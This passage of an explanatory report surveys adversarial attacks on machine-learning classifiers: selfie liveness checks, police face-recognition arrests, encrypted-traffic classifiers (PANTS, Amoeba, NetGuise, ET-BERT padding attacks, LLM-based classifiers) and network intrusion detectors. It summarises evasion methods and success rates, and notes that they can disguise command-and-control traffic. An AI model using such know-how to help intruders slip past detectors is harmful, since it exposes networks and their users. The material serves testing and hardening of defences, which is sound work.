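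BPCER matters because most people who take a selfie are honest. Suppose 1% of 100,000 selfies are attacks, the APCER is 5% and the BPCER is 3%. The check stops 950 of the 1,000 attacks but also rejects 2,970 genuine users, so about three-quarters of the people it rejects are genuine. Persona acknowledges that it treats all the failed selfies in its analysis as fraudulent, although its customers can set their own risk thresholds. Some of the 27 million may therefore have come from genuine users, and the same could be true of ID.me's 80,000.

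Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, points out that ISO/IEC 30107-3 was not designed for injection attacks. A camera-injection attack never puts a fake in front of the sensor, so a product can score perfectly on that standard and still accept an injected video. A newer European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the current European standard for identity proofing requires independent testing against CEN/TS 18099. The paper also investigates whether the small movements that a phone's sensors record while someone holds it could serve as an extra signal. A video injected on a desktop computer may come with movement data that are missing or don't match the footage.

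In the United States, the 2025 edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* sets separate rules for identity proofing, which establishes who someone is at enrolment, and for later logins. The limits on failed attempts and the 7% target are in the login rules. Jaklitsch attacked at the proofing stage, where the applicant supplies both the selfie and the document. For remote proofing, the 2025 edition added requirements on injected and forged media. It also allows methods that don't use biometrics, which helps people the software wrongly rejects.

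Passing an audit against such rules doesn't prove that a system resists fraud. In the document with the pictures of masks, ID.me writes that auditors check it against NIST's guidelines every year and that it has met them every time. Those audits used an older edition of the guidelines, and Jaklitsch still filed at least 180 claims.

### What victims face afterwards

The official loss in the California case covers the government's losses and leaves out the people whose names Jaklitsch used. A fraudulent claim can cause them trouble for a long time. Someone who later loses their job may find that the state has already paid a claim in their name. Because unemployment benefits are taxable in the United States, the victim may also receive a tax form for money that a thief collected, and then has to ask the state for a corrected one. The thief, or someone who buys the stolen data, can also use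 the same birth date and Social Security number elsewhere.

Victims then have to prove who they are to a system that has already accepted someone else under their name. If the company stored the thief's selfie, the real person may look like the impostor. ID.me's video chat let people get round this, but only if they had documents and time to wait. Stricter checks can also harm people who have no connection to any fraud. Vice reported on claimants whom face recognition had locked out of unemployment systems. For someone with no other income, even a short delay can mean a missed rent payment.

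People can replace a stolen card or password, but not their face. How much this matters depends on what the thief has taken. If Jaklitsch's licences showed his own picture, he didn't need his victims' faces, and the lasting damage came from their exposed personal data. Someone whose video selfie is for sale in a $12 package is in a worse position, because the recording will work wherever a service accepts an injected video and the matcher recognises that person. The victim can't withdraw the recording, but the service can make it less useful by asking for random movements, detecting virtual cameras or requiring a second factor, such as a cryptographic key on the user's own phone.

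Systems can transform a face vector before storing it and change the transformation after a database breach, so that the stolen vector no longer matches. This doesn't protect against someone with a photograph or video of the victim, because the software will process that in the same way as a genuine selfie.

### Wrongful arrests after ordinary false matches

Face recognition has also caused documented harm when no attacker was trying to fool it. Police typically search a large gallery for the face of an unknown suspect, which makes false matches likely. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, every match is wrong. Some systems always return the closest faces, even if none of them is a good match.

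In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had linked a poor-quality security-camera image to an old driver's licence photograph of him. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams out of a photo line-up. Police held him for about 30 hours. In New Jersey, Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in 2019 after police ran a face recognition search using the photograph on a fake driver's licence that a shoplifting suspect had given them. The suspect may have wanted to hide his identity, but there is no sign that he had altered the image to mislead a face matcher.

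*The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after false face recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, since police don't always disclose that they used the technology. Fraudulent selfies are far more numerous, but most of those counted were failed attempts, while the arrests are confirmed harm to identifiable people. For a person in the gallery, an ordinary false match is so far a better-documented danger than an adversarial example.

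Making the matcher more robust to perturbations would not have protected Williams, because nobody had perturbed the image. How the police used the match mattered more. A line-up is a poor check on a face search, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit, and a witness may choose that person because of the same resemblance. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest someone solely on the basis of a face recognition result, or of a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence that connects the person to the crime.

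## Testing classifiers of encrypted network traffic

A traffic classifier usually reads numbers that software computes from the packets, such as their average size, so a sender can change those numbers only by changing the packets. Someone who edits a photograph, by contrast, changes the same pixels that the face matcher reads. Researchers call the list of numbers the feature space and the packets themselves the problem space. An attack in feature space finds numbers that would fool the model, but that a working connection may not be able to produce.

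*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that uses both the shortest and the longest gap between packets. An attack that adjusts each feature separately can make the shortest gap longer than the longest one, which is impossible in real traffic. A tester who counts this as a successful attack overstates the risk. Jin and Apostolaki also found that training on such inputs lowered a classifier's accuracy on ordinary traffic without making it much more robust.

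### What a sender can change

A sender can pad a packet with meaningless bytes or delay it, but can't remove data that the other side needs or send data that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a connection starts with packets of 120, 600 and 300 bytes, and the sender wants it to look like traffic from a permitted application whose first packets are 200, 1,400 and 250 bytes. The sender can pad the first packet by 80 bytes and the second by 800, which adds 880 bytes to the original 1,020, an overhead of 86%. Padding can't fix the third packet, which is already 50 bytes too big.

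If the classifier uses only the average packet size, the sender can make up for those 50 bytes by padding the second packet to 1,350 bytes instead of 1,400. Packets of 200, 1,350 and 300 bytes have the same total, and therefore the same average, as the target's 200, 1,400 and 250. The packets would still differ from the target for a classifier that uses each size in order.

The sender could also split the third packet into one of 250 bytes and one of 50. The first three packets would then have the right sizes, but there would be a fourth, which the permitted application might not send. Some researchers allow splitting and others forbid it, so whether packets can shrink depends on the threat model. Limits on overhead matter just as much. With a limit of 30%, the sender could add only 306 bytes, enough to bring the first packet to 200 bytes and the second to 826.

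Timing is a little more flexible than size, because delaying one packet shortens the gap before the next if the next leaves on time. Most of the methods below, however, only lengthen gaps.

The altered connection also has to work. A packet on most networks can't exceed about 1,500 bytes, and the receiver has to recognise the padding and discard it. Delays that don't harm a download can make a phone call unusable. Changing traffic in both directions requires a cooperating computer on the far side of the classifier.

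### One perturbation for every connection

An attacker who alters an image has the whole image in front of them. A sender has to release the first packet before knowing what the tenth will look like. Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, avoided the problem by computing a single perturbation in advance that works on many different connections. With D for a set of sample flows, they looked for a δ such that

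f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for every x in D

The attack searches for a perturbation that fools the model on as many flows as possible. The perturbation can change packet sizes, add delays and insert dummy packets. Because it may break the network's rules, a separate function converts it into changes that follow them, and the search takes this conversion into account.

Nasr and colleagues tested the method on two ways of spying on users of Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. In website fingerprinting, an observer compares the pattern of someone's encrypted traffic with recordings of traffic from known websites. The perturbation cut the accuracy of leading fingerprinting models by 90% while adding 10% to the data sent. In flow correlation, an observer matches the traffic entering Tor with the traffic leaving it. Random-looking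 delays with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds reduced the share of true matches the model found from 90% to 20%.

Nasr and colleagues assume full knowledge of the model in their main results, but they report that the perturbations also transfer to other models. An observer who knows about the method can retrain the model. Nasr and colleagues found that defences borrowed from image recognition did little against the method, while training on the perturbations it produces worked better.

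### Learning from what gets through

A person trying to get past a national firewall does not know its model or the features the model uses, but may be able to see whether a connection is blocked. *Amoeba* (Liu, Diallo and Patras, 2023) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

For each packet, the program uses the packet's size and timing, and everything it has sent so far, to choose a new size and delay. It may pad the packet or split it, as long as the pieces together have room for the original data. The reward depends on whether the censor allows or blocks the flow. Over many flows, the program adjusts its choices to increase its total expected reward, including from later packets. It needs no gradient from the censor's model, so it also works against decision trees.

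Amoeba got an average of 94% of its flows past a range of classifiers in tests on traffic from Tor and another tunnelling tool. Liu and colleagues set no hard limit on how much data or delay it could add. They argue that no amount of padding changes what a message means to its recipient, whereas a perturbed picture of a panda must still look like a panda. That is true, but users may give up on a connection if it becomes too slow.

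Liu and colleagues also assume that, during training, the user has many machines with different addresses on both sides of the censor, can open any number of connections, and can reliably tell which ones the censor blocked. An organisation that runs a circumvention service might have all this, but a single user probably would not. Once trained, the program can work against similar classifiers without retraining.

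### PANTS: a gradient attack joined to a constraint solver

Jin and Apostolaki wrote PANTS for network operators who want to test their own classifiers, so it assumes full knowledge of the model. It combines an ordinary feature-space attack with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or shows that none exist. The conditions describe how the features are computed from the packets, what the attacker can do, and what the connection needs to work.

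In the earlier three-packet example, suppose the classifier reads the largest, average and smallest packet sizes (600, 340 and 120 bytes) and the attacker can only pad packets.

1. A feature-space attack, such as projected gradient descent, proposes values that should fool the model. Say it proposes a largest packet of 1,400 bytes, an average of about 617 and a smallest of 200.
2. PANTS ranks the features by how far the attack moved them on a common scale. Here the order is largest, average, smallest.
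3. The solver looks for packets that meet the attacker's limits and have a largest size of 1,400. It finds some.
4. PANTS adds the condition on the average. Packets of 150, 1,400 and 300 bytes satisfy both.
5. PANTS adds the condition on the smallest packet. No solution exists now, because 200, 1,400 and 300 already add up to more than the average allows, so PANTS drops this condition.
6. PANTS runs the classifier on the packets it found. They count as a success only if the label is wrong.

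The last check is needed because the packets no longer match all the feature values the feature-space attack produced. For models without gradients, such as random forests, PANTS uses an attack that estimates each feature's effect from the model's outputs.

Jin and Apostolaki tested three tasks: detecting VPN traffic, identifying mobile apps, and estimating the quality of video calls. They trained four kinds of model for each task. One attacker controlled an end of the connection and could delay the flow by up to 20% of its duration, insert up to 20 packets, and pad up to 20% of the existing packets. The other attacker was on the network path and could only add delay, within the same limit. Each attacker could alter traffic in only one direction.

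Across all these cases, PANTS had a median success rate of 35.3%, compared with 19.6% for Amoeba and 10.3% for blind perturbations (which were tested only on the two kinds of model that the method supports). The rates vary widely, so a single figure means little without the attackers and models it covers. When an app's developer altered the app's own traffic, PANTS fooled three kinds of neural network in 81%, 94% and 99.8% of cases. Jin and Apostolaki's summary on a Princeton blog puts the vulnerability of research classifiers at 70.33%, about twice the paper's median.

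The success rate of PANTS also varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for Amoeba. An operator who changes a classifier and retests it needs that consistency to tell an improvement from chance variation.

### Retraining on realistic flows

Jin and Apostolaki then used the flows that PANTS had found for adversarial training of the classifiers, and repeated the attack and the training several times. By their measure, which is based on attack success before and after training, the classifiers became 52.7% more robust on average across attacks by PANTS, Amoeba and blind perturbations. The improvement was about 50% or more against each.

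Retraining on Amoeba's flows worked less well, with an average improvement of 21.8%. It helped mostly against Amoeba itself, perhaps because Amoeba keeps exploiting one weakness after finding it. Hardening with PANTS also helped against attackers with larger budgets than the ones used in training. One network became 72% more robust against an attacker who could delay, pad and insert twice as much, and also split packets.

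Jin and Apostolaki's claim that the gain does not sacrifice accuracy is nearly right. The least accurate VPN detector scored 89.0% before hardening, and the least accurate hardened one scored 86.0%. That difference of three percentage points might matter to an operator who classifies millions of flows a day. In video-call estimation, the figures barely changed.

Some attacks still succeeded after hardening, and tests of this kind can't rule out attacks that nobody has tried. Certified robustness aims to rule them out by proving that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the label. Jin and Apostolaki object that an earlier certificate for traffic classifiers set this limit on features, because inserting a single dummy packet can push the features far outside it. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to make certification practical for traffic analysis.

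### NetGuise: the first thirty packets

Many operators have to classify a connection from its first few packets. Storing packets for millions of simultaneous flows takes a lot of memory, and a censor wants to block a connection before it carries much data. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) tested how easily a sender can fool these early classifiers under strict rules.

NetGuise may only pad and delay packets, not split, insert, drop or reorder them. By default, it may add at most 30% to the data and 50% to the duration. A program on the user's device shapes outgoing packets, and a cooperating relay beyond the censor shapes the replies. The goal is also stricter than in most tests, because the censor has to mistake the blocked traffic for one particular permitted application.

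The program first searches its own recordings of the permitted application for one to imitate. Good candidates have larger packets and longer gaps than the original, and their packets travel in the same directions, because NetGuise can't change direction. A neural network then compares the original with the chosen recording and proposes padding and delay for each packet, and a final step cuts the proposals back to what the limits still allow. Wu and colleagues trained this network on surrogate models and never queried the target. The four target classifiers had learned from separate data and had an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) above 92% on unaltered traffic.

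NetGuise was tested in two ways. In the full-window test, it received all of the first 30 packets before choosing how to change them. In the packet-by-packet test, it had to choose each change before the next packet arrived. The table shows the share of flows that the censor labelled as the chosen application. The packet-by-packet figures are averages over censors that label a flow after 5 to 30 packets.

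| Method | VPN data, full window | VPN data, packet by packet | Mobile data, full window | Mobile data, packet by packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding and delay | 3.8% | not reported | 3.2% | not reported |
| Blind perturbations | 18.5% | 15.5% | 22.2% | 4.1% |
| Amoeba | 61.7% | 13.9% | 64.0% | 1.6% |
| PANTS, adapted to an unknown model | 61.6% | not tested | 58.2% | not tested |
| NetGuise | 82.0% | 33.2% | 81.8% | 5.6% |

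Only the packet-by-packet figures describe something a user could do on a live connection. The full-window version would require the sender to hold back the first packet until the thirtieth was ready, but the thirtieth usually depends on replies to the first. Wu and colleagues explicitly treat 82.0% as an upper bound. Treating it as the risk to a deployed classifier would overstate that risk by a factor of about 2.5 on the VPN data and 15 on the mobile data.

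The 5.6% on the mobile data is barely above what random padding achieved in the other test. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to how much early packets vary on mobile networks, which makes the next packet hard to predict. NetGuise still caused the censor to mislabel 41.9% of the mobile flows and 56.3% of the VPN flows, which would be enough for someone who only wants to avoid one specific label.

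Amoeba's results show the risk of comparing success rates across papers. Its success rate was 94% under its own rules, about 62% when it had to imitate a chosen application within NetGuise's limits, and 13.9% when it also had to work packet by packet. The data and classifiers differed too, so the rules don't account for the whole drop. A tester who quotes only the 94% leaves out most of the conditions that determine it.

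### Which disguises work

A disguise's success depends on the permitted application it imitates as well as the method. In the full-window test on VPN data, NetGuise disguised internet calls as video streaming in 85.1% of cases and as chat in 78.5%. Streaming packets are on average 489 bytes larger than call packets, so the sender imitates them mainly by adding padding. Chat packets are only slightly larger than call packets but arrive much further apart, so the sender imitates them mainly by waiting between packets. An operator can use these differences to find weak spots without running an attack, because a blocked application with small packets can pass for a permitted one with large packets more easily than the other way round.

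Wu and colleagues also replayed 200 altered flows through a small simulated network to check that they survived real network software. The censor's classifiers mistook 80.1% of them for the chosen application, compared with 3.2% of the unaltered originals. In the replay, the success rate fell by about three percentage points for connections that relied on delays and about half as much for those that relied on padding, because the network added slight timing errors.

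NetGuise does not change the first message of an encrypted connection, which lists the encryption methods that the sender's software supports. This list often identifies the software, so a censor could notice a connection with the packet sizes of a streaming service and the opening message of a different program. Wu and colleagues did not test NetGuise against this check, nor did they consider censors that block known relay addresses or contact a suspicious server to see how it responds.

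### Four rounds of retraining

A censor that collects disguised flows can train on them, and the person evading it can then adapt. Wu and colleagues simulated four such rounds on the VPN data. In each round, they retrained NetGuise, used it to disguise the test flows, labelled those flows with their true applications, and trained a new censor on them and the original data.

NetGuise's success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after the first round and then to 52.4%, 46.8% and 43.5%. The best of the other methods ended at 17.8%. The censor gained less each time, which suggests that further retraining alone would have lowered NetGuise's rate only slowly. But the simulation favored NetGuise in two ways. It used the full-window version, so 43.5% is again an upper bound, and it trained each new censor only on the latest disguises, while a real censor could also train on the old ones.

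Reading more packets helped the censor more than retraining did. NetGuise altered only the first 30 packets, and a censor that read 50 reduced NetGuise's success rate to 43.6%. With 100 packets, the rate was 26.1%, and accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed high. The test did not include an adaptive attack. A sender who knew that the censor read 100 packets could alter all 100, though this would add more data and delay.

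The censor could instead ignore everything the sender can change. A classifier that used only the direction of each packet held NetGuise to 2.7%, but the classifier's F1 score on ordinary traffic fell from 97.2% to 41.5%. That is too inaccurate for a censor that wants to keep permitted services running.

### Classifiers that read bytes

Some recent classifiers read packets' bytes instead of their sizes and timing. One of them, ET-BERT, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It learns common byte patterns from a large amount of unlabelled traffic before developers train it for a specific task. Jing, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Pre-Padding* that random padding at the end of each packet hardly changed ET-BERT's accuracy, which stayed at about 98%.

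ET-BERT was more than 99% accurate on both datasets when given only the first 32 bytes of each packet, so adding bytes at the end could make little difference. The researchers therefore inserted bytes in front of the packet's contents and changed four fields of the TCP header, the part of the packet that keeps a connection's data in order. A program trained by reinforcement learning chose the bytes. Accuracy fell from 99% to 25.68% in the attack's best case.

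A program at the receiving end has to undo these changes, so the sender puts the original header values at the end of the packet. Jing and colleagues argue that routers will still deliver the packets because routing needs only the address information, which stays the same. Many firewalls also track TCP sequence numbers, which the method changes, and might drop the packets. An operator should therefore test the method on a network with such a firewall.

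The experiment also raises doubts about the 99%. The model was 93% accurate on one dataset using only the first 16 bytes it reads. Seok and Sohn report in *Adversarial Attacks on Pre-trained Deep Learning Models for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* that developers strip the addresses and port numbers before they train ET-BERT for a task. If Jing and colleagues did the same, those 16 bytes are the rest of the TCP header, which includes sequence numbers. Sequence numbers reveal little about which application someone is using, but they can show that two packets belong to the same connection. A model that has learned to recognise connections from its training data may do much worse on new ones, even without an attacker.

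Seok and Sohn fooled the traffic classifier ET-BERT by overwriting bytes of the encrypted contents with patterns common in real traffic, changing less than 10% of the traffic data. They describe the result as a transmission error that the network's normal procedures can handle, but those procedures discard the damaged data and resend it, or end the connection. A packet altered this way therefore carries nothing useful to the recipient. Jing and colleagues' method can restore the original, so it is much stronger evidence that someone could use a disguised connection.

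### Language models as traffic classifiers

Researchers have also begun to describe a flow's features in words and use a general language model to classify the flow as malicious or benign. Li (2026) tested seven language models this way in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*. This is not the Li who wrote the 2024 survey of cybersecurity.

Li sorted the features into three groups. The sender directly controls some, such as the number of bytes sent, and can influence others only by changing its behaviour over time, such as the rate of new connections. The rest, such as the size of the replies, depend on the other computer or the network. The attack changed only features in the first group, which made up 27 of 83 features in one dataset and 14 of 25 in another. Li used a surrogate made of decision trees to create the adversarial examples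 and gave the same examples to every target.

Whether the language models were more vulnerable than conventional models depended on the comparison. Compared with LightGBM, a conventional model made of decision trees, the language models were 7.2 times as vulnerable on one of five datasets, 1.4 times as vulnerable on another, about equally vulnerable on two more, and less vulnerable on the last. When Li averaged LightGBM with a conventional neural network, the language models were more vulnerable on all five. The first comparison is the relevant one for an operator choosing between a language model and LightGBM, and it doesn't show which is less vulnerable overall.

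All these attacks took place in feature space. Li acknowledges that the altered flows may contain fractions of a packet, and that the method ignores the links between features. For example, sending more bytes in the same time raises the data rate, but the method may change the byte count and hold the rate fixed. The test is more realistic than one that lets the attacker change every feature, but nobody replayed the altered flows on a network.

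### Slow, misrouted and blocked services

Jin and Apostolaki describe an operator that sends online games over a fast route with little capacity and everything else over a slower one with more capacity. A developer could pad and delay an ordinary app's packets so that the operator's classifier labels the app a game, which would give it an unfair advantage over its competitors. The same method could get an app around a speed limit on video or an office ban on file sharing.

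Moving other people's traffic could do more damage. Suppose the fast route can carry 1,000 megabits per second, games use 600, and all other traffic comes to 9,000 (these numbers are invented). If someone causes the classifier to mistake just 5% of the other traffic for games, another 450 megabits per second move to the fast route. The total of 1,050 exceeds its capacity, and every game on it slows down or disconnects. An attack with a success rate that looks negligible in a table could therefore cause an outage, because the volume of other traffic is so much larger than the route's capacity.

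Jin and Apostolaki suggest that a compromised router could do this by slightly delaying the packets that pass through it. This is a scenario rather than a reported incident, and an attacker who controls a router can disrupt traffic more simply by dropping packets. But delaying them slightly lets the router appear to work normally and also harms connections that never pass through it. An operator can limit the damage without improving the classifier by capping how much traffic can move to the fast route based only on the classifier's output.

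Disguises can also harm other users. If many people make blocked traffic look like video streaming, a censor that responds by tightening its classifier will probably block some real streaming. Padding also takes up network capacity. In Wu and colleagues' simulated network, it raised the load on a link from 75% of capacity to 93%, and the link dropped no packets. When the link was already full, padding pushed demand to 124% of capacity, and the link dropped 1.8% of packets.

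### When the classifier is the threat

In much of this research, the person who creates the adversarial example is the one who needs protection. Nasr and colleagues point out that their "adversary" may be a Tor relay that hides its users' traffic patterns from a malicious internet provider. Jing and colleagues go further and call the classifier the attacker and the person altering the traffic the defender. Similar methods could stop an observer from recognising someone's laptop by its packet timing. Readers therefore need to know whose success a reported rate measures. For a censored user, NetGuise's 33.2% success rate means that about two out of three disguised connections fail.

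A failure is less serious if the user can try again. Liu and colleagues expect a censor to block a single connection rather than a whole address, because thousands of unrelated services may share it. If each attempt on the VPN data succeeded independently with probability 0.332, a user would have about a 70% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.668³). The true chance may be lower, since some applications are harder to disguise than others. Repeated failures could also draw attention to the user.

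Someone who wants privacy, by contrast, needs every attempt to work, because one correct identification may be enough to get them into trouble. If a disguise hides a visit to a sensitive website nine times out of ten, a person who visits it 20 times has about a 12% chance of never being recognised (0.9²⁰).

Criminals can use the same techniques as these users. One of the categories that Wu and colleagues disguised, C2, covers tunnels and proxies. C2 is also the usual abbreviation for "command and control", the traffic that intruders use to direct infected computers. In the full-window test, NetGuise made this category look like video streaming in 85.8% of cases. That could let someone behind a national firewall reach a banned service, but it could also cause a company to miss an intrusion.

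## Testing network intrusion detection

An intruder's traffic must fool the detector and still do its job, such as guessing passwords, overloading a server or carrying commands to an infected computer. For defenders, malicious flows are so rare that most of the alarms they get are false, even with a good detector.

### Signatures, anomalies and trained classifiers

Signature-based detection compares traffic with patterns from known attacks, such as a particular sequence of bytes. It raises few false alarms, but it misses a new attack until someone writes a signature for it. Anomaly detection learns what ordinary traffic looks like and flags deviations. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes a common design, the autoencoder, which is a neural network that compresses each record and then tries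 to rebuild it. Because developers train it only on benign traffic, it rebuilds familiar traffic accurately and unfamiliar traffic badly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

Another design is a classifier trained on labelled examples of both benign and malicious traffic. Most of the experiments below target this design, which researchers often also call anomaly detection. Malicious traffic can evade the classifier by falling on the benign side of its decision boundary, even if it looks quite unusual, whereas it has to look ordinary to get past an autoencoder.

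Sources disagree about how common signature-based and rule-based intrusion detection systems still are. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) says that signature systems have become less common. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against Deep-Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System in Industrial IoT* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) says that rule-based tools such as Snort and Zeek remain prevalent. The answer affects the risk because an attacker who only changes packet timing leaves the bytes as they were, so a signature that matches those bytes will still raise an alarm unless encryption hides them.

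### What an evasive intrusion has to preserve

Some intrusions tolerate changes better than others. A denial-of-service attack has to deliver many packets in a short time, so, as Yao and colleagues point out, it loses its effect if too few arrive. A web request that exploits a database flaw may fit in one packet, and delaying it by a second doesn't make the attack less effective.

Password guessing falls in between. *PLAA* (2026), which builds adversarial traffic packet by packet, found that evasive brute-force attacks departed further from their original pattern than other attacks did, perhaps because slowing them down gets them past the detector. An attacker who tries 10,000 passwords at ten a second finishes in about 17 minutes. At one a minute, the attack still works, but it takes about a week, which gives the defender more time to notice it.

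Valid packets do not prove that an intrusion still works. In *Adversarial Traffic Modifications for the Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, Simidžioski (2021) first applied the fast gradient sign method without constraints and got packets that the receiving computer would drop. After she added network rules to the optimisation, most of the packets were valid and arrived correctly, but she called for more experiments on whether the original attacks still worked.

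### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, 100 of them malicious. The detector catches 95% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones. Attackers then find a disguise that cuts the detection rate to 40%.

| | Ordinary attacks | Evasive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows detected | 95 | 40 |
| Malicious flows missed | 5 | 60 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
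| All alarms | about 1,095 | about 1,040 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.7% | 3.8% |

The detector misses twelve times as many malicious flows, but the daily number of alarms falls by only 55, or 5%. The count would typically vary by about 33 in either direction by chance, and real networks vary far more between weekdays and weekends, so an operator could not distinguish the drop from normal variation.

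The false alarms also take up the time of the analysts who have to find the real ones. At five minutes each, 1,095 alarms take 91 hours to read, so an organisation with fewer than twelve analysts working eight-hour shifts has to leave some of each day's alarms unread.

One intrusion usually produces several flows, which gives the defender several chances to notice it. Suppose it produces ten, and analysts have time to check a random quarter of all alarms. If the flows are independent, the analysts will see at least one genuine alarm from 93% of intrusions when the detector catches 95% of flows, and from 65% when it catches 40%. Between those two cases, the share of flows the detector misses rises twelvefold, from 5% to 60%, but the share of intrusions that nobody notices rises only fivefold, from 7% to 35%. However, flows with the same disguise tend to be caught or missed together, so the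 true share of unnoticed intrusions could be higher.

Many experiments use thresholds that would cause too many false alarms on a busy network. Bunzel and Siwakoti's target flags anything with a larger error than 95% of benign training traffic, so it would raise about 50,000 false alarms for every million benign items. An operator would have to raise that threshold, which would let attack traffic have a larger error without being flagged than it could in the experiment.

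### Three attacks on flow records

TIKI-TAKA, an early framework for testing these detectors, first appeared in 2020. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras trained three neural networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of benign traffic and 14 kinds of attack. Their black-box attacker learned only whether the detector accepted each flow. It could change 22 of the 65 features by up to 20% each. Most of those 22 relate to timing.

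Zhang and colleagues attacked three networks with 50,000 malicious flows and five search methods. The highest success rate against any one network was 35.7%. Averaged over the three networks, the methods succeeded with 17% to 31% of flows and needed between 357 and about 95,000 queries per success. The researchers changed only the feature values and produced no packets. Some of the features describe the timing of the victim's replies, which an attacker cannot set directly.

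Success rates varied widely around the average. One kind of slow denial-of-service flow fooled the simplest network more than 90% of the time with most methods, but never fooled the convolutional network. The attacks also often succeeded with types of intrusion that the detectors already handled badly. When the simplest network had to name the type of intrusion, it labelled 97% of unaltered "infiltration" flows as benign, so part of the measured success may be ordinary error.

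The detectors' alarms would be less reliable at realistic base rates. In the test data, where 16% of flows were malicious, about 97% of the simplest neural network's alarms were correct. Its precision and detection rate imply that it flagged about 0.6% of benign flows. On the example network above, it would raise over 6,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1.5% of its alarms would be correct.

*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attack meant to get altered flows past both an intrusion detector and a second detector that looks for adversarial examples. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. At each step, the attack nudges some features towards a wrong label, and the model then adjusts the whole record to resemble real traffic. The attack nudges only features that correlate weakly with the others (16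 to 30, depending on the dataset).

The attacker had full knowledge of the target model. On UNSW-NB15, a dataset from 2015, the simplest target model classified 89.1% of unaltered flows correctly. The fast gradient sign method cut this to 16.4%, while NetDiffuser cut it only to 65.7%. Kumar and colleagues then put MANDA, a detector of adversarial examples, in front of the target. Accuracy on the traffic that MANDA let through rose to 62.2% under the fast gradient sign method but fell to 46.8% under NetDiffuser, so NetDiffuser was the stronger attack only when the detector was in place.

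Their "attack success rate" is the relative drop in accuracy after this filtering, not the share of intrusions that got through. For NetDiffuser it is (89.1 − 46.8) / 89.1, or 47%. The advertised improvement of "up to 29.93%" is in percentage points, a rise from 5.58% to 35.51% in the most favourable case. The operator of a live network has no correct labels from which to compute accuracy, and the alarm count barely changes whether accuracy falls moderately or steeply. This weakens Kumar and colleagues' argument that a moderate fall attracts less attention than a steep one.

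NetDiffuser also changed only features. Two weakly correlated features can still depend on each other. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that changing the shortest packet length can affect the average length, yet the attack may change one without adjusting the other.

Debicha and colleagues attacked detectors for the Internet of Things (networked devices such as cameras and sensors) without querying them. They split each of two datasets, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, in half between the defender and the attacker. The attacker trained a surrogate model and altered three features: the flow's duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent. The attacker moved these towards the average for benign traffic in growing steps until the surrogate classified the flow as benign.

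Suppose a malicious flow sends ten packets in 0.5 seconds and the average benign flow lasts 2.5 seconds. If each step covers a tenth of the difference, the first attempt lengthens the flow to 0.7 seconds and the second to 0.9. The sending rate depends on the duration, so it falls from 20 packets a second to about 14 and then 11. The method tries each feature alone before trying combinations, to keep the number of changes small.

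The detection rate of XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, for distributed denial-of-service flows fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Every model's detection rate for backdoor traffic fell from over 90% to under 10%. These are the most extreme results; averaged over the different surrogate models, the four target models still detected 49% to 64% of the altered flows.

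Debicha and colleagues explain how an attacker could delay, pad, add or withhold packets to produce these values, but they tested altered flow records, not packets sent over a network. Moving towards the benign average can also mean sending fewer packets or bytes, which might stop a flooding attack from working. Since both halves of each dataset came from the same laboratory network, the attacker's surrogate was probably better than an outsider could build.

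### Do these tests overstate the threat?

Yao and colleagues argue that an adversarial test has limited relevance unless it reflects what a real attacker can do. Nobody can convert a feature such as bytes per second back into packets. Real attackers also rarely know the target detector's features and parameters or see its output. Random changes to traffic can break the protocol or the attack.

Bunzel and Siwakoti provide the clearest evidence for the first objection. They reproduced an attack that changes only the gaps between packets. The altered traffic shifted the detector's score as intended while it was in memory, but when they saved it as an ordinary packet recording and read it back, the score returned almost to its original, malicious value. Saving the traffic undid much of the perturbation because a recording stores times in whole microseconds and its timestamps must move forward.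 A live network would add larger timing errors than saving the file does.

Old datasets are a further weakness. Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a dataset from 1999. On UNSW-NB15, their decision tree had an F1 score of 57.7% on unaltered traffic and 63.2% on one set of adversarial examples. Attacks on a detector that poor are weak evidence about one that an operator would choose to run. Popular datasets also contain mistakes. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, another of the datasets in the NetDiffuser experiments.

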